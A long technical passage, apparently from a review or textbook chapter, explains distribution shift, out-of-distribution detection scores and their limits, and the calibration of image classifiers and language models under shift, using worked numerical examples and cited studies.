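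With 1,000 patients from each period, a significance test would almost certainly detect all three changes, including the two harmless ones, so it would not identify the harmful one. To do that, the hospital has to combine each group's new share with that group's error rate in the validation data. This works only if those error rates have not changed, which is one of the difficulties of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data.

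### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

An image contains too many numbers for most of these tests, so analysts first reduce it to a shorter list. *Failing Loudly* (Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of doing this, using simulated changes to image collections. The most effective approach overall was to run two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier.

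Kore and colleagues applied similar methods to a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in Ontario. Their detector picked it up late, and the diagnostic classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. They used one network to reduce each chest X-ray to 512 numbers, added the classifier's 14 outputs, and compared samples by maximum mean discrepancy. Each comparison used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. Radiologists could plainly see the change, because cloudy patches in both lungs had become common and patients with other diseases were staying away.

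The stable AUROC is weak reassurance, partly because it pools 14 conditions. In addition, the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, cover findings such as pneumonia and lung opacity but not COVID-19. The score therefore does not measure whether the classifier could help distinguish COVID-19 from other diseases.

The detector compared each period with a recent one rather than with the validated baseline, so it raised alarms at the start of the first wave and again at its end, when the images were becoming more normal. Such a detector could miss a slow change, because neighbouring periods would differ little. The team also did not correct its *p*-values for repeated testing, so some alarms over a long series would be due to chance.

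Detection depended heavily on which group of patients had increased. With 4,000 images per sample, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30% more. The researchers could not explain the difference. They point out that it could be unfair, since a hospital might notice a change that affects one group and miss the same change in another.

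Input monitoring can also help correct a flawed check of accuracy. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels a fixed number of men and women every month. Suppose that its classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and that the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once 90% men. The sample shows an error rate of 9.2%. If women become 90% of the patients, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the sample still shows 9.2%. By counting the men and women who arrive, the hospital would see that it needs to change its sample.

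### Changes in what people ask language models

People's requests to language models also change, and Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to measure how much this affects performance. Their framework, LENS, uses English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They built 192 pairs of settings in which the prompts differed by month, type of user or place. They classified users by how early each had started using the service and how many prompts each sent per day.

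For each pair, they fine-tuned a small model on prompts and answers from the first setting, then tested it on prompts from the second. They compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on data from the second setting, using GPT-4o to judge which gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts. Across three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they made 57,600 comparisons. The table also gives MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two collections of text. It was 0.96 for random samples of the prompts and would be near 0 for very different collections.

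| Difference between settings | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Other types of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Other places | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average share of comparisons that the first model lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy or quality. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose 100%. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that weren't ties. In the comparisons across months, that would have been about 41% of the total, so a loss rate of 44% is a small effect. The effect tended to grow with the time between training and testing. One model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7 and won 30%.

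The results for types of user are harder to explain. Prompts from different types of user overlapped more than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate was almost twice as high. One reason may be that in the tests across months, the opponent trained on all months up to the test month, so the two models' training data came partly from the same period. In the other tests, the training data came from separate groups. Frequent users also tend to send the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the opponent may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. The paper gives loss rates only for shifted settings, and a comparison between models trained on two random samples would have helped to rule this out.

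The size of a shift was a poor guide to how much it hurt performance. A developer who monitored only MAUVE would have worried least about new types of user. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, was no better, since it was slightly lower for other types of user than for random samples. The differences between places were partly due to language, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French, even though they had filtered for English.

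These were small models, each lightly fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 examples. LENS did not test a large general-purpose model, which would probably lose less because it has learned from a far wider range of requests.

### Far, near and new variants of the familiar

An input can be novel in ways that call for different responses. For a chest X-ray classifier, a photograph of a car is far from the training data. An X-ray showing a lung disease that was absent from training is near the training data because it looks like thousands of other X-rays, but none of the classifier's labels is correct for it. A known disease imaged on a new scanner is a new variant within a known category, so the existing label is still correct. A rare type of fracture is also a new variant if the classifier only has to mark images as normal or abnormal. For a coding agent, a request for a poem would be far, a request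 for code in an unfamiliar programming language would be near, and a request to use a new version of a familiar library would be a new variant.

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often call the change a semantic shift when the input belongs to a new class and a covariate shift when its label is still valid. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are usually much harder to detect than very different ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) measured this on eight image collections, each covering a single field, by reporting the share of novel images a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. One detector let through 1% of images from other fields and 81% of novel images from the same field.

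The best response to a new variant is often to classify it correctly, since flagging it would waste somebody's time. A detector's score may not show which response is appropriate. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the scores for several types of novel image were all clearly different from those for familiar images but overlapped heavily with each other. A hospital that receives such an alarm still has to find out whether it needs a new label, more training data from a new scanner, or nothing.

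### Scoring a single input

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number *z*_c for each class *c*, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A low maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top class, marks the input as novel. This score requires no extra computation and is competitive with more elaborate ones, but it depends only on the differences between logits. A cat-and-dog classifier that gives a photograph of a cat logits of 9 and 5 has a confidence of 98.2%, and it has the same confidence if it gives an aeroplane logits of 4 and 0.

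The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The score is about −9.0 for the cat and −4.0 for the aeroplane, so a threshold between the two would flag the aeroplane. This works only if novel inputs produce smaller logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features, the list of numbers φ(*x*) that the classifier computes just before the logits. The analyst finds the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

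$$M(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix converts the distance into standard deviations. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 3. An input 3 units from the average on the first feature scores 9, but an input 3 units from the average on the second scores only 1, because a difference of that size is ordinary for that feature.

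### When novel images get a higher likelihood

A more direct approach is to train a generative model on the familiar data, have it estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of each new input, and flag inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained several types of generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. The same happened with other pairs of collections, including when a model trained on pictures of clothing was given handwritten digits.

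Their explanation, for one type of model that they could analyse mathematically, involves the average and the variance of the pixels. As *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019) summarises it, the house numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but vary less around it. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the familiar images each number varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1, and that the model has learned this perfectly. The log density of an image is then

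$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2$$

For a typical familiar image, the sum of squares is about 3,072. For images from another source with the same average but a variance of 0.25, it is about 768. The log density of the novel images is therefore higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, which is a very large difference. A blank image, with every number at 0, has the highest density, but the familiar source would almost never produce one. The region around it contains so few of the possible images that almost no familiar images fall there, despite its high density.

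In this example, an analyst could flag images whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. But that would miss a novel source with the same variance as the familiar one. Several other definitions of a typical image are possible, and they flag different images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason why a better density model need not be a better detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are proportional to

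$$\frac{p(x\,|\,\text{novel})}{p(x\,|\,\text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be novel. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar values far below zero ranks every larger number as more suspicious, and reaches 0.92. Nobody could choose the wrong model on purpose without knowing where the novel values lie.

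### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

This lack of information about novel inputs also limits what any training method can achieve. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and novel data, however many examples it sees. If familiar and novel data overlap, the best boundary depends on how common novel inputs are there, and the training examples contain no information about that.

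Some of Fang and colleagues' impossibility results hold even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but they also prove that detection is learnable under certain conditions. For the usual fully connected networks, without overlap, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem is of little practical help with a dataset of a million images. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

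*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for inputs far from the familiar ones. It uses a weaker definition of learning, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the data instead of requiring one number that is enough for all cases. If every novel input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

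Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can be impossible, even by their weaker definition, if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap but have no minimum distance between them, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Their positive result is also hard to apply in practice, because filling in a region takes a huge number of examples when there are many features. With only ten features, each divided into ten intervals, there are ten billion cells to cover. Detectors that work in practice must rely on more regularity in the data than the theorems assume.

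### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to recognise new ones. Maximum softmax probability measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual an input's features are. In their view, neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and no adjustment to the scores will fix this.

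A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, for example, never had to learn what separates a cat from a dog, so dogs produce almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score tells dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty can also make familiar images look unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

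To find out how much of the failure is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel images to train on. Even with features from a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC fell more than 5% short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear method might separate images that a linear one cannot. The ordinary detectors did worse, and much of their additional error came from features that did not help distinguish novel images from familiar ones. The useful features varied with the novel images, and those that best revealed one novel collection made the detector worse at recognising others.

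Training a network on some novel examples is a common remedy, but it doesn't ensure that the network will recognise others as novel. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as novel but often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Another common remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about a large collection of images from outside its familiar classes. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Other methods measure disagreement among many plausible models, but this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though seeing a million more cats doesn't make dogs any less novel to a classifier.

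Lee and Kang (2026) provide strong evidence in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that fitting a detector to novel examples can teach it to recognise the particular collections those examples came from, and make it worse at recognising others. They tested detectors on one collection of novel images after fitting them either to other images from that collection or to several different collections. For a linear detector on classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC was 94.5% when the detector was fitted to the same collection and 74.7% when it was fitted to different ones. A score that needed no novel examples reached 80.8%. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection was harmless.

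Some apparent detector failures come from errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly novel class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran presents this result as complementing Li and colleagues' argument, not refuting it, because ordinary detectors still did worse than a reader trained with labels. The gap was small for memos, where the Mahalanobis score reached 0.937 and the trained reader 0.985. It was much larger for messages from an online group about Mac hardware, where every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the trained reader scored 0.882.

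A classifier's features may also contain more information about novelty than the usual scores use. *CORE* (2026) splits the features into a part that determines confidence and a remainder that the logits ignore, and finds that the remainder separately indicates whether an input belongs to a known class. Combining the two parts gave an average AUROC of 84.9% over five settings, the best of the methods compared. A perfect score is 100%, so many unfamiliar inputs still go undetected. The method also doesn't help when an unfamiliar input has the same features as a known class, such as a dog whose features match those of cats.

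How much these failures matter depends on what the detector is for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how many wrong decisions it catches, whether or not the inputs are novel. By that standard, some of Li and colleagues' examples look less serious. A photograph with several objects is familiar, but if the classifier is likely to choose the wrong one, a person should probably look at it anyway. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another let through more than 95% of examples from a second collection that poses the same task. The model may have answered many of these correctly, and flagging those would not have prevented any errors. The dogs are still a serious problem, because every one gets a wrong label and most would pass without an alarm.

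A detector that passes such a test has been validated only for the classifier used in the test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. A network's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse on networks trained in less conventional ways. A team that retrains its classifier therefore has to validate the detector again, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

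## Why a classifier can stay confident where it is unreliable

If a network mistakes a dog for a cat with only 40% confidence, a person can check the answer. But the confidence often stays high, partly because calibration is an average over many cases and can be lost when the mix of cases changes. Also, nothing in an ordinary network makes confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data.

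### Two ways to score confidence

Calibration is perfect if confidence and reliability agree at every confidence level *c*:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of decisions:

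$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 decisions have a confidence of about 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have a confidence of about 70% and 60% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

Failure-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means some threshold separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance for deciding when to abstain.

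A classifier can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose two classifiers are each right 80% of the time. The first assigns a confidence of 80% to every decision. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no help in finding its errors. The second assigns 99% to every right decision and 98% to every wrong one. Its ECE is about 19 points, but its AUROC is 1, and a rule that abstains below 98.5% would catch every error. We could also repair its calibration by converting 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%. Converting the first classifier's confidence in this way would not help us find its errors, because all its decisions have the same confidence.

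### How errors in calibration cancel

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 90% to every decision, and is right on 95% of familiar cases and 45% of novel ones. If a share *s* of its cases is novel, its reliability is

$$0.95\,(1-s) + 0.45\,s = 0.95 - 0.5\,s$$

If 10% of the validation cases are novel, the classifier is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If half of its cases are novel a year later, it is right 70% of the time, and its expected calibration error has risen from zero to 20 percentage points.

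The classifier's confidence was wrong for both groups from the start. It was 5 points too low for familiar cases and 45 points too high for novel ones, and these errors cancelled out because there were nine times as many familiar cases. Recalibrating on the new mixture would lower every confidence to 70%, which is 25 points too low for familiar cases and 25 points too high for novel ones. A lasting fix requires some way to tell the two groups apart, so that each can be given a different confidence.

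Real models have errors that cancel like this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for them without deciding in advance which groups to compare. They score each outcome *Y* as 1 or 0 and subtract the model's confidence *f*(*X*). The average of this difference at a given input *x* is

$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

In the example above, δ is +0.05 for familiar cases and −0.45 for novel ones. A single outcome depends mostly on chance, so the method estimates δ by averaging over similar inputs. It trains a network to place inputs close together if the model's confidence errs in the same direction on them, with a penalty that ensures each input has enough neighbours for a stable average.

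They applied this to 12 language models and four benchmarks, which makes 48 combinations, and checked the results on held-out questions. In 18 combinations, the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions had a calibration error at least 6 points above the overall figure, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. The differences between regions grew with model size in several model families, perhaps because larger models improve faster in some subjects than in others. All 12 were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants, so the figures may not apply to chat products.

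Among other things, such averages hide that a classifier can be much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even at the same confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues tested an image classifier on ordinary photographs mixed with drawings, toys and other renditions of the same objects. They divided the images into fifths by how typical they were of the training data and compared decisions with similar confidence. Where confidence was between 66% and 94%, it exceeded accuracy by 4 percentage points for the most typical fifth and by 35 for the least typical.

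They also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, under idealised conditions. Even when the model has the right form, training on a limited sample makes it overconfident, and more so for inputs further from the centre of the data. Roughly, the fitted weights contain noise, which adds more to the score when the input is larger. This overconfidence shrinks as the training set grows.

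### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from its data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a more extreme result for ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces every negative sum with zero. In their proof, they multiply an input *x* by a larger and larger number α and examine how the network's confidence changes.

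The network zeroes the same units for all inputs that make the same sums negative. For these inputs, the remaining computation is only weighted sums of weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear formula in each. A network with *N* units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of zeros, so the number of regions is finite.

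As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. With finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for each class *k* is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

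where the weights *v*ₖ and the constant *a*ₖ no longer change. The class with the largest ⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate. Calling it class 1, its softmax confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} e^{-\alpha\,\langle v_1 - v_k,\, x\rangle\, -\, (a_1 - a_k)}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. If there are two classes and the difference between their logits is 0.5α − 1, for example, the confidence is 50% at α = 2, 98.2% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20.

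The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Identical weights would be very unlikely in a trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the lead. Dividing the logits by a constant does not prevent high confidence, because the differences between them still grow without limit. The result does depend on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, so all the logits approach zero and the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

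Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others, and most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved those values back into the range, at least 98.7% of the images still produced confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce extreme overconfidence, although these were noise images that nobody would deliberately give a classifier.

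Confidence falls on more ordinary unfamiliar images, but far too little. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 94.9% on new images of those classes, 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on classrooms. None of the ten classes is right for a house number or a classroom, and an even split across them would give 10%. The theorem shows only that the architecture does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so these figures do not follow from it.

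It may matter more for tables of numbers. If a hospital's software starts recording a blood test in a different unit, one input can be 1,000 times as large as any in training. The same reasoning usually applies when a single input grows, unless the software limits its size before the network receives it.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on images of house numbers but rose from 73.8% to 74.5% on images of classrooms. The network still reached 99.9% confidence when noise was multiplied by a median factor of 45, compared with 8 without this training.

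### The Bayesian reply and its limits

Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that relying on a single set is the main cause of overconfidence. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights and averages their predictions. The different sets of weights agree near the training data, where they all had to fit the same examples, and disagree further away, which pulls the average towards an even split between the classes.

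For two classes, let *m* be the average difference between the logits and *v* its variance across sets of weights. The confidence is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Far from the data, *m* grows in proportion to α and *v* in proportion to α². The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to produce this effect. A developer can add one to a trained network with little extra computation, and with two classes it doesn't change the network's decisions.

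A level below 1 may still be far too high. As an invented example, suppose *m* = 3α. The table shows the confidence for a single set of weights, for a narrow distribution (*v* = α²), for a wide one (*v* = 25α²), and for the narrow one with an additional variance of 0.01α³.

| Factor α | Single set | Narrow | Wide | Narrow, with cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 92.7% |
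| 10 | 100% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.2% | 72.3% | 96.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.2% | 72.3% | 61.7% |

The narrow distribution barely helps. The wide one keeps confidence low far from the data but also lowers it on familiar inputs (α = 1), where 93% confidence may well be justified. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Their proofs cover only two classes, but their experiments with more classes gave similar results.

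The cubic term comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add the uncertainty that would come from infinitely many further ReLU units, which makes the variance grow with α³. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and the confidence tends to an even split between the classes, however many there are. They designed the extra variance to be negligible near the training data so that it does not disturb familiar predictions. Because it is negligible there, the basic version does little about a novel input that lies close to the training data, such as an X-ray of a rare fracture. A variant that also measures distance in the network's internal features is meant to help with such inputs.

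### Familiar categories with unseen subtypes

By 2019 there were many Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods for improving confidence estimates, but most had been tested on data similar to the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods under dataset shift. Later researchers concluded from this work that a model generally becomes less accurate and less confident as images degrade.

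Unfamiliar kinds of object may not produce the same warning. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (August 2026), Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu trained classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on others. A classifier might learn "bird" from 34 kinds of bird and then be shown other kinds. The images are of normal quality and "bird" is still the right answer. They trained five architectures from scratch on collections drawn from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a large set of wildlife photographs, and two of the five on CIFAR-100.

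On every collection except iNaturalist, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on unseen subtypes, while confidence fell by only 7 to 16. On iNaturalist, where the categories were biological orders and training covered 3,427 species, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with seen subtypes listed before unseen ones.

| Categories | Accuracy | Confidence | Failure-detection AUROC |
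|---|---|---|---|
| 25 from ImageNet | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 0.931 → 0.783 |
| 17 living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 0.928 → 0.748 |
| 26 non-living things | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 0.917 → 0.757 |
| 25 iNaturalist orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 0.895 → 0.846 |

The fall in AUROC means confidence also became worse at distinguishing errors from correct predictions. A team that abstained on the least confident 20% of cases would let through many more mistakes on unseen subtypes than it would expect from its validation results.

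The ReLU theorem cannot fully explain this overconfidence. It does not cover two of the five architectures, ViT and ConvNeXt, because they use components that are not piecewise linear, yet they were overconfident too. The images of unseen subtypes are also ordinary photographs, much closer to the training data than the inputs in the proof.

To test whether any loss of accuracy would have the same effect on confidence, Su and colleagues degraded the images of seen subtypes with up to 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur. They adjusted the severity until each corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes had. Averaged over the four collections in the table, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points in both cases, so confidence fell too little in both, but the shortfall was much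 larger for unseen subtypes. The comparison has the least support for iNaturalist, where only three corruptions could match the small loss of accuracy.

Recalibrating with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant *T*, helped to some extent. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence. Choosing *T* on seen subtypes reduced ResNet-50's ECE on unseen ones from 21.7 to 17.8 points on the 25 ImageNet categories and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Choosing *T* on unseen subtypes reduced ECE on those to between 2 and 5 points but raised ECE on seen ones to about 10. As in the 90% example, no single correction suits both groups.

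Su and colleagues add that even the ideal temperature cannot restore the lost AUROC, because changing the temperature leaves the order of confidences unchanged. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only when there are two classes. With more, a new temperature can swap two inputs if one has a single close rival class and the other has many distant ones, but there is no reason to expect such swaps to move the errors to the bottom of the ranking.

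Out-of-distribution scores, which might have shown where to apply a stronger correction, detected unseen subtypes poorly. Maximum softmax probability separated unseen subtypes from seen ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on the three ImageNet-based collections and 0.56 on iNaturalist. At a threshold that flagged 5% of seen subtypes, it flagged at most 16% of unseen ones. The Mahalanobis score was slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. As with the dogs whose features matched those of cats, the network never had to learn what distinguishes one bird from another.

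The variety of the training data made a large difference. With 117 kinds of dog in training, accuracy on unseen kinds was 96.0% and the ECE was 2.2 points. With three kinds of big cat, accuracy was 5.3% and the ECE was 80.6 points, though some of these errors may come from confusion between "cat" and "big cat", which were separate categories. In another experiment, increasing the number of subtypes per category from one to four, with the number of images fixed, reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 31 to 23 points, so variety helps even without more data. A developer could therefore count the subtypes in each category before deployment and be most wary of categories with only a few.

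### Newer vision models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, which implies an average confidence of roughly 77%. ViT, an older model, was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8 points. On new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The newer models' ECE also fell as the researchers corrupted images more severely.

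The newer models can be well calibrated under shift without their confidence following their accuracy. Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 86% and a confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers both to 70%. Its calibration is now perfect on average, but its confidence fell by 7 points while its accuracy fell by 16. Hekler and colleagues likewise explain that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, but the newer ones had started out underconfident. ConvNeXt was underconfident enough at the start that it remained so even under severe shift.

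Recalibration can remove this protection. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar images cut ConvNeXt's ECE on those images from 9.4 to 1.6 points. But on severely corrupted images, it made EVA's calibration worse than it was without scaling, by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 at the highest. A team that tunes confidence to fit its validation data exactly may therefore lose protection that it will need later.

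The models' training probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than architecture, because both studies tested versions of ConvNeXt. Su and colleagues trained a small one from scratch, and it was overconfident by 4 points on seen subtypes of the 25 ImageNet categories and by 25 on unseen ones. Hekler and colleagues used a larger one pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much bigger collection with about 22,000 classes. When Su and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.75.

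The studies also tested different kinds of novelty. Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet tests used corrupted, re-collected or unusually difficult images of classes that the models had trained on, and included no new subtypes. Using Su and colleagues' 25 ImageNet categories would not have tested the three newer models on new subtypes either, because the unseen subtypes in those categories came from ImageNet-22k, on which all three models had already trained.

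Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, come closer to connecting the two. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. One task, from the same source that Su and colleagues used, has 17 categories of living things and tests on unseen subtypes. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not the models' size. However, the pretraining data probably included many of the "unseen" animals, so the large models may be better calibrated because fewer inputs are novel to them, not because they handle novelty better.

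Many of the other methods that Roschewitz and colleagues found to improve calibration under shift made it worse on familiar data for several tasks, as we would expect if these methods mostly lower confidence everywhere. Training a model to aim for slightly less than full certainty and rewarding it for spreading probability over several classes together halved the calibration error on two shifted tasks. Including some unrelated photographs of textures when recalibrating reduced calibration error under shift on all eight tasks. Averaging the predictions of several models, by contrast, improved calibration on both shifted and familiar data.

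Pretraining also seems to protect less when the new task has little in common with the pretraining images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of their architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, to medical images, then tested them on corrupted photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error rose with classification error for all four, including the newer ones. They conclude that the good results on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar data, although they did not vary the training to confirm this. The skin-lesion results are probably the better guide for a hospital, because its scans look little like the photographs used in pretraining.

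## Confidence of language models and agents on unfamiliar tasks

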